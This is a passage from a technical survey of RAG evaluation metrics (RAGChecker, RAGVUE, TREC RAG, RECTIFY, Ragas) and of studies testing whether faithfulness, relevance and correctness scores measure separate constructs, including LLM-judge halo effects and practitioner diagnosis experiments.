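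The remaining scores concern omissions. Suppose the reference answer has eight claims and the retrieved passages contain seven of them. The system's answer includes five of those seven, plus the one the passages lack. Recall is the share of reference claims in the answer, here 6/8 = 0.75. Claim recall, which measures the retriever, is 7/8 = 0.88. Context utilization is the share of the retrieved reference claims that reached the answer, here 5/7 = 0.71. Both claims missing from the answer were in the passages, so the generator is responsible for both omissions.

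GPT-4 paired with BM25, a keyword-based retriever, had results similar to the worked case. Averaged over ten datasets, its precision was 61.0% and its faithfulness 87.9%. Replacing BM25 with an embedding-based retriever raised faithfulness by 5.0 points but precision by only 1.0. The share of claims that were correct and supported rose from 57.6% to 60.6%, while the share that were wrong but supported rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. About two fifths of the gain in faithfulness therefore came from claims that RAGChecker counts as wrong.

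Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Prompting generators to be faithful, use the context and ignore noise raised average faithfulness from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but it also raised noise sensitivity from 35.4% to 38.1%.

In these results, "wrong" means only that a claim is missing from the reference answer. Answers from the GPT-4 systems averaged 12 claims, and any true detail that the reference omits counts as noise. GPT-4 also expanded many of the reference answers from short ones, so it partly determined which details they included. The noise figures therefore overstate the number of false claims by an unknown amount.

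Self-knowledge may understate how much the generator relied on memory. *RAGChecker* attributes correct claims found in no passage to the generator's own knowledge, which is plausible. But the generator may also have recalled some of the five supported claims from its training, so the score of 0.1 is a minimum.

RAGChecker separates most of the hotel answers. The old policy does not contain the reference answer, "180 euros", so it counts as an irrelevant passage:

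| Answer | Precision | Faithfulness | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Hallucination | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "150 euros" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "180 euros" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "200 euros" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Staff book hotels through the travel desk" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last answers have identical scores, although one gives an outdated limit and the other gives no limit. RAGChecker has no score for answer relevance, so its precision score combines accuracy and relevance. The context contained nothing better than the old limit, so the term "noise sensitivity" wrongly suggests that the generator was distracted. Claim recall, which is 0 in all four cases, indicates a problem in the document collection or the retriever.

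### RAGVUE's aspects of a question

*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) separates completeness from relevance without a reference answer. A language model lists the aspects of the question that an answer should cover. The question "What is the hotel limit, and who can approve a more expensive hotel?" would have two. Retrieval coverage is the share of aspects that at least one passage supports, and answer completeness is the share that the answer addresses. If coverage is 1 and completeness is 0.5, the generator left out something the passages supported. If both are 0.5, the generator may have had nothing more to report.

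Three other scores correspond to the triad. Retrieval relevance is the share of passages that a judge rates at 0.7 or higher for usefulness. Answer relevance considers only the question and the answer, and its instructions exclude factual correctness. Strict faithfulness is the share of claims that the context fully supports, which requires names and dates to match exactly.

The last two of the seven metrics are clarity, which grades the writing, and calibration, which tests the judge. Calibration repeats a metric with different models and settings, then subtracts the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 1. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a calibration score of $1 - (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Murugaraj and colleagues point out that judges can agree closely and still be wrong, since they may share a bias.

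The constructs still overlap somewhat, since partial answers score lower on answer relevance and an omission can therefore reduce both relevance and completeness. Completeness also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. An answer with a wrong limit and the wrong approver still addresses both aspects, and "150 euros" can score 1 on every RAGVUE metric if the question asks only for the limit.

RAGVUE's automatic mode also combines its separate scores. It reports the harmonic mean of retrieval relevance and coverage, and a weighted blend of strict faithfulness, answer relevance, completeness and clarity. In the blend, a high clarity score can partly offset a low faithfulness score.

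Murugaraj and colleagues criticise Ragas for giving a faithfulness score of 1.0 to a poor answer about whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The answer began "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". They attribute the score to Ragas looking only for contradictions, but the published Ragas procedure checks whether the context supports each statement. The judge may have made a mistake, or it may have extracted the remark about missing evidence as a statement and accepted it. The example is more useful as a comparison within Ragas, because the newer "response groundedness" metric, which measures nearly the same construct, gave the same answer 0.0.

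### Nuggets and citations at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses human assessors in its annual RAG competition. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur et al., 2026) describes separate assessments of passages, content and citations. The 105 questions were long requests with several parts, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and the business of sport. Systems answered in at most 400 words and cited a source for each sentence.

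Before assessors graded the passages, language models split each request into simpler parts, which people reviewed and edited where necessary. The assessors then gave a passage 2 if it covered one part, 3 if it covered two or three, and 4 if it covered more. The prompt for the automatic version also lowers the grade by one or two levels for irrelevant material, so that grade reflects both coverage and focus.

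Assessors judged content using nuggets, short facts that an answer should contain. Language models extracted the nuggets from relevant documents, assessors edited them, and each was either vital or merely useful. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer states in full, so it measures completeness. A false sentence can lower it only by using up some of the word limit.

To score citations, assessors compared each sentence with the first source it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences. If one sentence has full support, another has partial support and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported even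 if a retrieved passage supports it, so recall depends on how often the system cites sources as well as on whether they support its sentences.

The results show why the competition needs both assessments. Among the 20 entries that assessors graded fully by hand, "no-llm-refined" had the best human-assessed citation support (0.84) but the lowest nugget score (0.06). Its name suggests that it extracted text instead of writing new sentences, which would make support easy. The entry with the best nugget score, 0.39, scored only 0.36 on support. Across all 20 entries, the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published tables, is close to zero (−0.04). Assessors graded nuggets on 22 requests and citations on 17, so some of the mismatch may come from the choice of requests.

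The 2025 competition also had a task in which every team received the same ranked passages. This made generators easier to compare, because differences in retrieval could not explain differences in their answers. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers removed the task in 2026. The 2026 rules allow answers of up to 1,024 words and reward nugget coverage, citation support and success in side-by-side comparisons.

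Irankhah and colleagues raised citation precision without adding any support. Their system checked its citations and deleted the ones that failed, which raised precision on development data from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24.3% of the sentences had no citation. A team that made this change and reported only precision would appear to have improved its evidence.

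Their official results also suggest that the generator left out facts that the retrieved documents contained. By human assessment, the retrieved documents had a nugget gain (a measure of how many of the required facts they contained) of 0.910, but the answers covered only 46% of the vital facts. The comparison is approximate because the generator did not use exactly the documents that the assessors scored.

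A side-by-side preference combines several judgements, since a person can weigh content, support and style in any proportion. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, had two entries in the human comparisons. When assessors judged answers as a whole, they preferred the entry built on an open-weight model, despite its lower coverage scores. In a second round, where the guidelines directed assessors towards nuggets, the other entry did better. Although the two rounds used different requests, the reversal is a reason to report the assessors' instructions with any preference score.

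### The frameworks compared

An asterisk marks metrics that need a reference answer or a prepared list of facts. ARES needs human labels instead.

| Construct | Ragas | ARES | TruLens | RAGChecker | RAGVUE | TREC RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Context relevance | Context relevance | Context relevance | Context precision* | Retrieval relevance | Passage grade |
| Sufficiency | Context recall* | Part of context relevance | None | Claim recall* | Retrieval coverage | Nugget gain* (2026) |
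| Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Answer faithfulness | Groundedness | Faithfulness | Strict faithfulness | Citation support |
| Answer relevance | Answer relevancy | Answer relevance | Answer relevance | None | Answer relevance | None |
| Accuracy | Answer correctness* | Part of answer relevance | None | Precision* | None | None |
| Completeness | Answer correctness* | Part of answer relevance | None | Recall* | Answer completeness | Nugget score* |
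| Reliance | None | None | None | Partly, self-knowledge* | None | None |

No framework fully measures reliance, because none changes the documents and reruns the system. Accuracy is the next weakest row, and every dedicated score in it depends on the reference answer being right.

Mehta, Ojo and Curry, in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, also conclude that Ragas and ARES do not properly check correctness. They call RAGChecker's claim checking redundant because it resembles how Ragas calculates faithfulness. The procedure is similar, but RAGChecker also applies it to the reference answer, and that second comparison reveals the three wrong claims in the worked case.

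Metrics with the same name can give very different scores. When only the first two of twenty passages are useful, context precision is 1 in Ragas but 2/20 = 0.1 in RAGChecker, which measures the share of passages that are relevant. In the worked case, RAGChecker's hallucination score is 0.1 because it counts only the claim that is both wrong and unsupported. RAGVUE counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, so it would count two of the ten claims. The answer "Los Angeles" fails on answer relevance in ARES but should do well in RAGVUE, whose relevance metric excludes correctness.

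Commercial tools use more names for these metrics. AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists the metrics in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications. Bedrock's "context coverage" corresponds to context recall in Ragas and claim recall in RAGChecker. It is the only metric for which the page says users must supply a reference text. "Completeness" measures how fully the answer addresses the aspects of the question, as in RAGVUE. Bedrock also has separate scores for correctness, faithfulness, refusals and two properties of citations. It has no metric called answer relevance, and the nearest is "helpfulness", an overall grade of how useful an answer is.

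AWS defines each metric separately, but how to repair a system with a correctness score of 0.5 depends on the other scores. If context coverage is also 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.95, the generator is probably reporting what it receives, and the retriever needs work. If coverage is 0.95 and faithfulness is 0.5, the generator is adding claims of its own. If both are 0.95, the answers may rely on the wrong part of the context, or the passages may conflict.

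### From scores to repairs with RECTIFY

*RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, September 2026) describes a program of the same name that uses fixed rules to interpret scores jointly in this way. The program takes answers that RAGVUE has already scored and proposes changes to the system.

1. Two filters remove cases that need no repair. One removes correct refusals. The other removes answers that are close to the reference answer and grounded in the context.
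2. The program checks the remaining cases for four kinds of failure in a fixed order: answering when the system should have refused, poor retrieval, poor grounding and poor writing of the answer. Retrieval comes before grounding because faithfulness is hard to interpret when the passages are weak. If a case has two kinds of failure, the program records the second as well.
3. Within each kind, the program assigns a more specific fault from a list of 23, such as irrelevant passages or unused evidence.
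4. Cases with the same fault share a "repair card", which proposes a change. For irrelevant passages, the card may suggest re-ranking. For a question with several parts, it may suggest retrieving more passages.
5. A developer edits, approves or rejects the card, and can rerun the affected cases to see whether the change helps.

Murugaraj and colleagues tested RECTIFY on 100 questions about invented companies, using three retrievers:

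| Fault | Keyword search | Embedding search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence for only part of the question | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Unused evidence | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Cases needing repair** | **16** | **5** | **6** |

Embedding search left five cases and combined search left six, but a developer could not have seen from these totals that the faults were different. Four of the embedding search cases needed more evidence, while five of the combined search cases needed a change to the generator's instructions.

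The paper estimates that RECTIFY reduces the number of decisions a developer has to make by 97%. Across the three retrievers, a developer who inspected every low-scoring case would review 238 cases, whereas RECTIFY produced 7 repair cards. Most of the reduction comes from the filters, which cut the 238 cases to 27 before any grouping. The filters use reference answers and labels showing which questions the documents can answer. Without them, RECTIFY still runs, but it would have sent 177 cases for repair.

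Only three of the 23 faults occurred in the small test, so most of the rules remain untested. None of the three concerned grounding or a failure to refuse. Two of the definitions are also nearly identical. "Evidence ignored" is classed as a retrieval fault and "underused evidence" as a generation fault, but both describe relevant passages that the answer did not use. A developer who picks the wrong label could end up investigating the wrong component.

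Another 4 to 7 cases per retriever passed neither filter but matched no fault. The paper does not analyse these cases, but "150 euros" could fall into such a group. The filter would keep it because it differs from the reference answer, even though RAGVUE's scores could all be perfect, and none of the 23 faults covers outdated documents.

Rerunning the system gives the most direct evidence of whether a repair works. Re-ranking improved all seven cases with irrelevant passages. Retrieving six passages instead of three improved five of eight cases, left two unchanged and made one worse. The same small model, Mistral-7B, generated and scored the answers, so some of these improvements may reflect bias in its scoring.

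## Evidence on whether existing metrics separate the constructs

The frameworks give faithfulness, relevance and correctness separate scores, but the scores could still rise and fall together. Researchers have tested this by damaging one part of a pipeline at a time and by comparing many metrics on the same answers. Their results give good reason to doubt several popular metrics, but seldom show what those metrics measure, because few of the studies have human labels for each construct.

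### Damaging the retriever and the generator separately

Guo ran 500 questions from Natural Questions under four conditions. To make retrieval worse, Guo replaced the top-ranked document. To make generation worse, Guo had Llama-3-8B write the answers instead of GPT-4o, with the same context and settings. The average scores were as follows (RGB is another benchmark for RAG):

| Metric | Good retrieval, strong generator | Good retrieval, weak generator | Poor retrieval, strong generator | Poor retrieval, weak generator |
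|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Ragas answer relevance | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| ARES context relevance | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| RGB | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Ragas faithfulness fell by 0.17 with worse retrieval and by 0.14 with a weaker generator. A developer who saw it drop from 0.88 to about 0.72 could not tell whether the retriever or the generator was at fault. The thesis describes these drops as 19.3 and 15.9 percentage points, but those figures are relative changes (0.17 is 19.3% of 0.88).

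ARES context relevance was far more selective, falling by 0.33 with worse retrieval and by only 0.03 with a weaker generator. Guo explains that ARES judges the documents independently of the answer, but the ARES classifiers do read the answer. This may account for the small drop with the weaker generator, since the context was the same.

Together, the two metrics show whether the fault lies in generation or retrieval. Faithfulness of 0.74 with context relevance of 0.89 indicates a weak generator, while faithfulness of 0.71 with context relevance of 0.59 indicates poor retrieval. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on Ragas faithfulness alone, but not against including it in a set of metrics.

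The table does not establish Guo's conclusion that Ragas faithfulness lacks discriminant validity. Faithfulness depends on both the answer and its context, so worse retrieval may really make answers less faithful. If the best document is missing, the generator may fill the gap with information from its training. Guo's own taxonomy includes a similar failure, in which the documents lack the answer and the system fabricates one instead of declining. A perfect judge of faithfulness could therefore have produced the same row of scores.

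Human labels in all four conditions would settle this. If people found 88% of the claims supported with good retrieval and 71% with poor retrieval, the drop would be real. If they found 88% and 86%, nearly all of the drop would be an error in the metric. The weaker generator needs the same check, since Llama-3-8B may well stray from its context more often than GPT-4o.

A much larger experiment gives more favourable evidence. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found that retrieval quality and Ragas faithfulness depend on different components. It also compared how gains add up across 450 configurations. Judging by their separate effects, three retrieval techniques should together have improved the retrieval score by 47%, but they improved it by only 17%. Gains in faithfulness added up almost fully. If the faithfulness score only tracked retrieval quality, its gains should have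 fallen short similarly.

The retrieval scores in this comparison came from 93 questions and the faithfulness scores from a separate 56, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. The faithfulness scores also depended on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 examples that GPT-5.1 had judged, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.44. At that level of agreement, averages over many answers can still rank pipelines reliably, but scores for single answers are uncertain.

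### Twenty frameworks on the same answers

Neloy and Islam (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, applied 20 evaluation frameworks to the same 200 questions, contexts and answers from three fields of knowledge. The correlations between pairs of frameworks ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. The frameworks formed three clusters:

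| Cluster | Average correlation within the cluster |
|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.55 |
| Mixed methods | 0.63 |
| Outliers (BERTScore, GaRAGe, HALT-RAG, QAFactEval and RAGChecker) | 0.01 |

Neloy and Islam conclude that current frameworks "do not measure a unified construct". That is probably true, since many of the frameworks were designed to measure different things. Their most striking statistic is weak support for it, however. They report an $I^2$ of 99.81%, meaning that chance explains almost none of the variation between frameworks. The figure comes from a test statistic $Q$ of 10,055.63:

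$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (n-1)}{Q} = \frac{10{,}055.63 - 19}{10{,}055.63} = 0.9981$$

Here $n$ is the number of frameworks, so the calculation compares their 20 average scores. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers would also have very different averages, although they measure the same thing and correlate perfectly.

The correlations are more informative, but a low one has several possible causes. Two metrics may measure different constructs, or they may measure the same construct badly. Random error lowers correlations in a predictable way. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two constructs and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of their metrics (how well each agrees with itself when repeated), the expected correlation between the scores is

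$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Two metrics would correlate at 0.21 if each had a reliability of 0.6 and their constructs correlated at 0.35, but also if each had a reliability of 0.21 and both measured the same construct. A sample in which nearly all the answers are faithful would lower the correlation further, because faithfulness would vary little between answers.

Low agreement shows that the frameworks are not interchangeable, so a faithfulness score from one is not comparable with a score from another. If two faithfulness metrics disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a faithfulness metric and a correctness metric should disagree about an answer like "150 euros", which is supported but false. A median over all 190 pairs includes both kinds of disagreement, so a low median does not by itself show that any metric is wrong.

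Neloy and Islam also had the three clusters vote on each item. They found 92.5% of the items contested and only 6% unanimously judged faithful. The contested share is high partly because the outlier cluster was given a vote, even though its frameworks hardly agree with one another. A voter who tossed a coin would break half of all otherwise unanimous verdicts.

### RAGChecker and human ratings

RAGChecker, an outlier in that comparison, performed very well in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, which compared metrics with human ratings. Quentin Brabant, a researcher at the telecommunications company Orange, used metrics from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik to score one system's answers to 96 questions about the company's business documents. Two colleagues rated each answer from 1 to 5. A factual and relevant answer with the right amount of detail received 5, an incorrect answer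 2 and an off-topic answer 1.

RAGChecker's recall, which compares the answer with a reference answer, correlated very strongly with these ratings, unlike the faithfulness metrics, which do not use the reference.

The two studies are compatible. The human raters judged whether answers were factual, which RAGChecker's precision and recall are designed to measure. Most reference-free frameworks measure whether the context supports the answer. If the RAGChecker score in Neloy and Islam's comparison used the reference, it should have differed from those frameworks' scores. A metric can be an outlier because it is poor or because it measures something the others do not, and correlations among metrics cannot distinguish the two.

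RAGChecker's claim recall correlated with the human ratings at nearly 0.7, which is puzzling because this metric scores the retriever without using the system's answer. Ordinary recall, which counted how many of the annotated words the retriever found, correlated with the same ratings at only 0.35.

Brabant doubts that better measurement of retrieval can explain such a high correlation, and suggests that claim recall also reflects how difficult a question is. Easy questions may have answers that are simple to find in the passages and simple for the generator to write. To see why this matters, imagine a metric that scores only the easiness of the question:

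| Question | System | Human rating | Easiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | B | 4 | 0.9 |
| Hard | A | 2 | 0.3 |
| Hard | B | 1 | 0.3 |

The easiness score correlates with the human ratings at 0.95, but it cannot show that A is better because it gives both systems the same marks. Nobody could detect this problem with only one system, as in Brabant's study. Researchers can fix it by having several systems answer each question, calculating the correlation across systems for each question, and averaging the results. The easiness score in the example would get no credit because it doesn't vary within a question.

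Question difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because claim recall may also measure retrieval better than word-level recall does. Claim recall gives credit for a passage that contains the right fact in an unannotated place, which word-level recall misses. The study cannot separate this advantage from the effect of difficulty. The high correlation makes claim recall worth testing further but does not validate it. Brabant concludes more firmly that a metric which correlates poorly with the ratings does not measure what the raters were rating.

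### Judges that let one criterion colour another

Many of the metrics in these comparisons use an LLM judge, whose overall assessment of an answer may influence every grade it gives. Psychologists call this bias in human raters the halo effect. In the old ratings of teachers, for example, scores for intelligence correlated with scores for voice quality.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case of overlap between criteria in a popular chatbot benchmark. Four LLM judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. They were told in the prompt not to mix the criteria, but for most pairs of criteria the rankings still correlated above 0.93. The separate grades also explained the overall verdicts poorly. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, they left about 90% of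 the variation in the verdicts unexplained.

Scores for different criteria can correlate highly even when the judges have not confused the criteria, because a chatbot that is better at one may also be better at the others. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) compares LLM judges with a human expert on translations of mathematics into a formal language. On flawed translations, the LLM judges' grades for logical preservation, mathematical consistency and formal quality correlated moderately with one another, while the expert's grades for the same aspects correlated weakly or slightly negatively. The judges therefore seem to have distinguished the aspects less well than the expert did, although the comparison relies on only one expert.

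People also have this fault. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's grades after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. The average was 0.26. An initial comparison suggested that some LLM judges had more halo than trained human raters, but the human raters had graded different essays, in English, on different skills.

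When judges and people graded the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question still open, because the measure depends heavily on how the model is fitted. The same human raters had scored between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only people.

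Grading each skill in a separate call reduced the median halo among six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions for five of the six. This is encouraging for RAG frameworks that use a separate prompt for each metric. Ragas goes further by using different procedures for faithfulness and answer relevance, so the two scores do not come from one overall grade. A custom judge that returns faithfulness, relevance and correctness in one response is at greater risk of a halo effect.

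Scoring each criterion in a separate call only partly solves the problem. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, doing so changed the scores considerably but left the order of the models the same. A judge may also misapply a criterion even when scoring it alone. The survey *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that LLM judges often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and confuse qualities as different as fluency and relevance.

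None of these experiments used RAG answers, so the size of the effect in RAG evaluation is unknown. They do show that giving a judge two differently worded instructions does not guarantee two separate measurements.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several constructs with several methods, is the standard test for this problem. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for testing language models in general, describes the matrix's purpose as separating real variation in a trait from the effects of the measurement.

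Oro and colleagues did not set out to build such a matrix, but their results for 50 questions about books fill a small one. It covers answer relevance and correctness. Ragas measures both, TruLens supplies a second measure of relevance, and BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, supplies a second measure of correctness:

| | Ragas relevance | TruLens relevance | Ragas correctness | BEM correctness |
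|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ragas relevance** | (0.63) | | | |
| **TruLens relevance** | **0.20** | (0.48) | | |
| **Ragas correctness** | 0.13 | 0.27 | (0.85) | |
| **BEM correctness** | 0.22 | 0.19 | **0.74** | – |

Bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same construct. Figures in brackets show how well a metric's scores with GPT-4 as the judge agreed with its scores with GPT-3.5, which is a rough substitute for reliability. All figures not in brackets use GPT-3.5 where a judge is needed.

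*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which used the method to check ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. In simplified form, there are three:

1. Each metric agrees with itself better than with any other metric.
2. Two measures of the same construct agree well.
3. They agree with each other better than either agrees with a measure of another construct, even one that uses the same method.

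Correctness meets all of them as far as the data go, but relevance does not. The two correctness measures correlate at 0.74, and neither correlates above 0.27 with a measure of relevance. The two relevance measures correlate at only 0.20, while TruLens relevance correlates at 0.27 with Ragas correctness. With 50 questions, each of these low correlations has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the difference between 0.20 and 0.27 means little, but the gap between 0.20 and 0.74 is too large to be chance.

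The 50 questions about films gave a similar result. The two relevance metrics correlated with each other at 0.39, but TruLens relevance correlated more strongly with the two measures of correctness (0.48 and 0.52). On this evidence, two metrics called "answer relevance" do not measure the same thing. The good result for correctness should be treated with some caution, because both correctness metrics use the same reference answer and would share any error in it.

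Guo provides part of a matrix for faithfulness: the human ratings used in the factor analysis, and the correlation of 0.71 between Ragas faithfulness and Ragas relevance on the same items. It does not provide the correlation between Ragas faithfulness and the human ratings of groundedness. Ragas faithfulness would pass the third criterion on this comparison if that correlation were 0.85, but fail if it were 0.5, because it would then agree less with human judgement of its own construct than with another Ragas score.

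The matrix works only if its methods are really different, and several LLM judges do not count as several methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

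All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case.

A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other responses that people had graded on ordered scales. In every set, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. These conclusions held whether the LLM judges graded one criterion at a time or the whole list at once.

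A convincing matrix for RAG therefore needs human ratings as one of its methods, and these must be collected carefully too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators of chatbot answers confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and some seemed to score by an overall feeling. If different people rated each construct from a written definition, one person's general impression would not influence all the ratings.

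Even perfect metrics will correlate highly if almost every answer in the sample is either good or bad in all respects. The sample should therefore include many answers like the four in the hotel example, where one property holds and another fails. It should also include answers from several systems to each question, so that question difficulty cannot produce the correlations. Some answers should come from good retrieval and others from damaged retrieval. Guo's four conditions with human labels for faithfulness, relevance and correctness would meet most of these requirements.

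### How many unfaithful answers Ragas detects

A metric can respond mainly to its own construct and still miss many failures. Guo collected 400 answers that experts had confirmed as faithfulness violations and ran Ragas on them, counting a score below 0.7 as a detection. Ragas detected 36.8% of them (95% confidence interval 32.2% to 41.7%).

The 0.7 threshold explains part of this low rate. If one of an answer's three claims is unsupported, the answer scores 0.67 and Ragas detects it. If one of four is unsupported, the answer scores 0.75 and passes. A long answer can contain several invented claims and still score above the threshold.

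The definition of a violation also matters. Guo attributes 38% of the misses to answers from the generator's memory, 29% to "selective emphasis", in which an answer stresses some retrieved facts and neglects others, and 21% to faulty reasoning from supported premises. Faulty reasoning is a clear failure of faithfulness. An answer with selective emphasis may contain only supported claims, which makes it faithful by the definition of Es and colleagues, though misleading. An answer from memory may also match the context, in which case the fault is that the generator relied on its memory instead of the context.

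Ragas detected about 147 of the 400 answers, or 37%. If selective emphasis does not count as a violation, the detection rate rises to about 45%. Also excluding answers from memory raises it to about 64%, although some of those answers probably contradicted the context, and Ragas should have detected them. The experts' definition of faithfulness apparently differed from the one Ragas measures, which is an example of construct conflation.

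The thesis also lists a much higher detection rate for faithfulness violations, 71.4%, in its table of failure types. That table draws on Ragas, ARES and RGB, which may explain some of the difference, but Guo does not reconcile the two numbers. Neither comes with a false-alarm rate, and because all 400 answers were violations, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) uses a fairer measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad answers that a judge catches and the share of good answers that it passes. A judge that flags everything therefore scores only 50%. The best version of the paper's judge, FaithJudge, scored 84%, and its errors tended to be missed hallucinations. This result isn't directly comparable with Guo's because the judges assessed different answers, but it suggests that an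 LLM judge can do considerably better than 36.8% implies.

Guo's main claim is that current metrics miss 83% of failures in working RAG systems. Weighting each detection rate in the table by the frequency of its failure type gives 19.6% detected and 80.4% missed, which fits the more cautious "over 80%" that Guo uses elsewhere. But 48.1% of all failures are of types that no metric in the table is meant to measure, such as outdated documents and answers in the wrong format. Much of the 83% is therefore due to missing metrics rather than to metrics that fail to separate constructs.

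### Whether separate metrics help people find faults

If conflated metrics matter in practice, people should diagnose systems better with separate ones, which Guo tested in two studies with practitioners. Both studies used a system with two deliberate faults, outdated documents and unfaithful answers, and counted a diagnosis as correct only if it named both faults.

In the first study, 24 people diagnosed the system from its Ragas scores and then from a set of separate metrics. With the Ragas scores, three people (12.5%) found both faults, and 75% of the group proposed repairing the generator first. With the separate metrics, 21 (87.5%) found both faults. The improvement is large, but everyone saw the separate metrics second, after already studying the problem once, and some might have improved with any second report. Giving half of them the separate metrics first would have shown how much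 of the gain came from practice.

The second study avoided this flaw by assigning 32 people at random to one of three groups:

| Information | Correct diagnoses | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas scores | 3 of 11 | 27% | 6–61% |
| Separate metrics | 9 of 11 | 82% | 48–98% |
| No metrics | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

Guo reports $p = 0.012$ from Fisher's exact test for the difference between Ragas and the separate metrics. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of metric had no effect. However, the test gives 0.030 for the study's counts, or 0.015 if it considers only an advantage for the separate metrics. Guo applied a stricter threshold of 0.017 because the study made three comparisons, and the two-sided result of 0.030 is above it. Guo also describes this comparison as the main hypothesis, registered in advance, which makes the usual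 threshold of 0.05 defensible, and the result is below that threshold.

The advantage of separate metrics over no metrics is less certain. The reported p-value is 0.049, but the same test gives 0.08 when run on the counts of 9 of 11 and 4 of 10. The Ragas group did slightly worse than the group without metrics, but with groups this small, a difference of one or two people could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence that Ragas scores mislead people, and Guo does not treat it as an independent finding.

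The second study is better evidence because it used random assignment. Its result favours separate metrics but does not show that the separation caused the improvement. One of the two faults was outdated documents, which no Ragas score measures. Guo's proposed metrics include retrieval adequacy, which covers whether the information is current. If the separate report included that score, its readers had a clue to this fault that the Ragas group lacked. A fairer test would give both groups the same measurements, combined into one score for one group and listed separately for the other.
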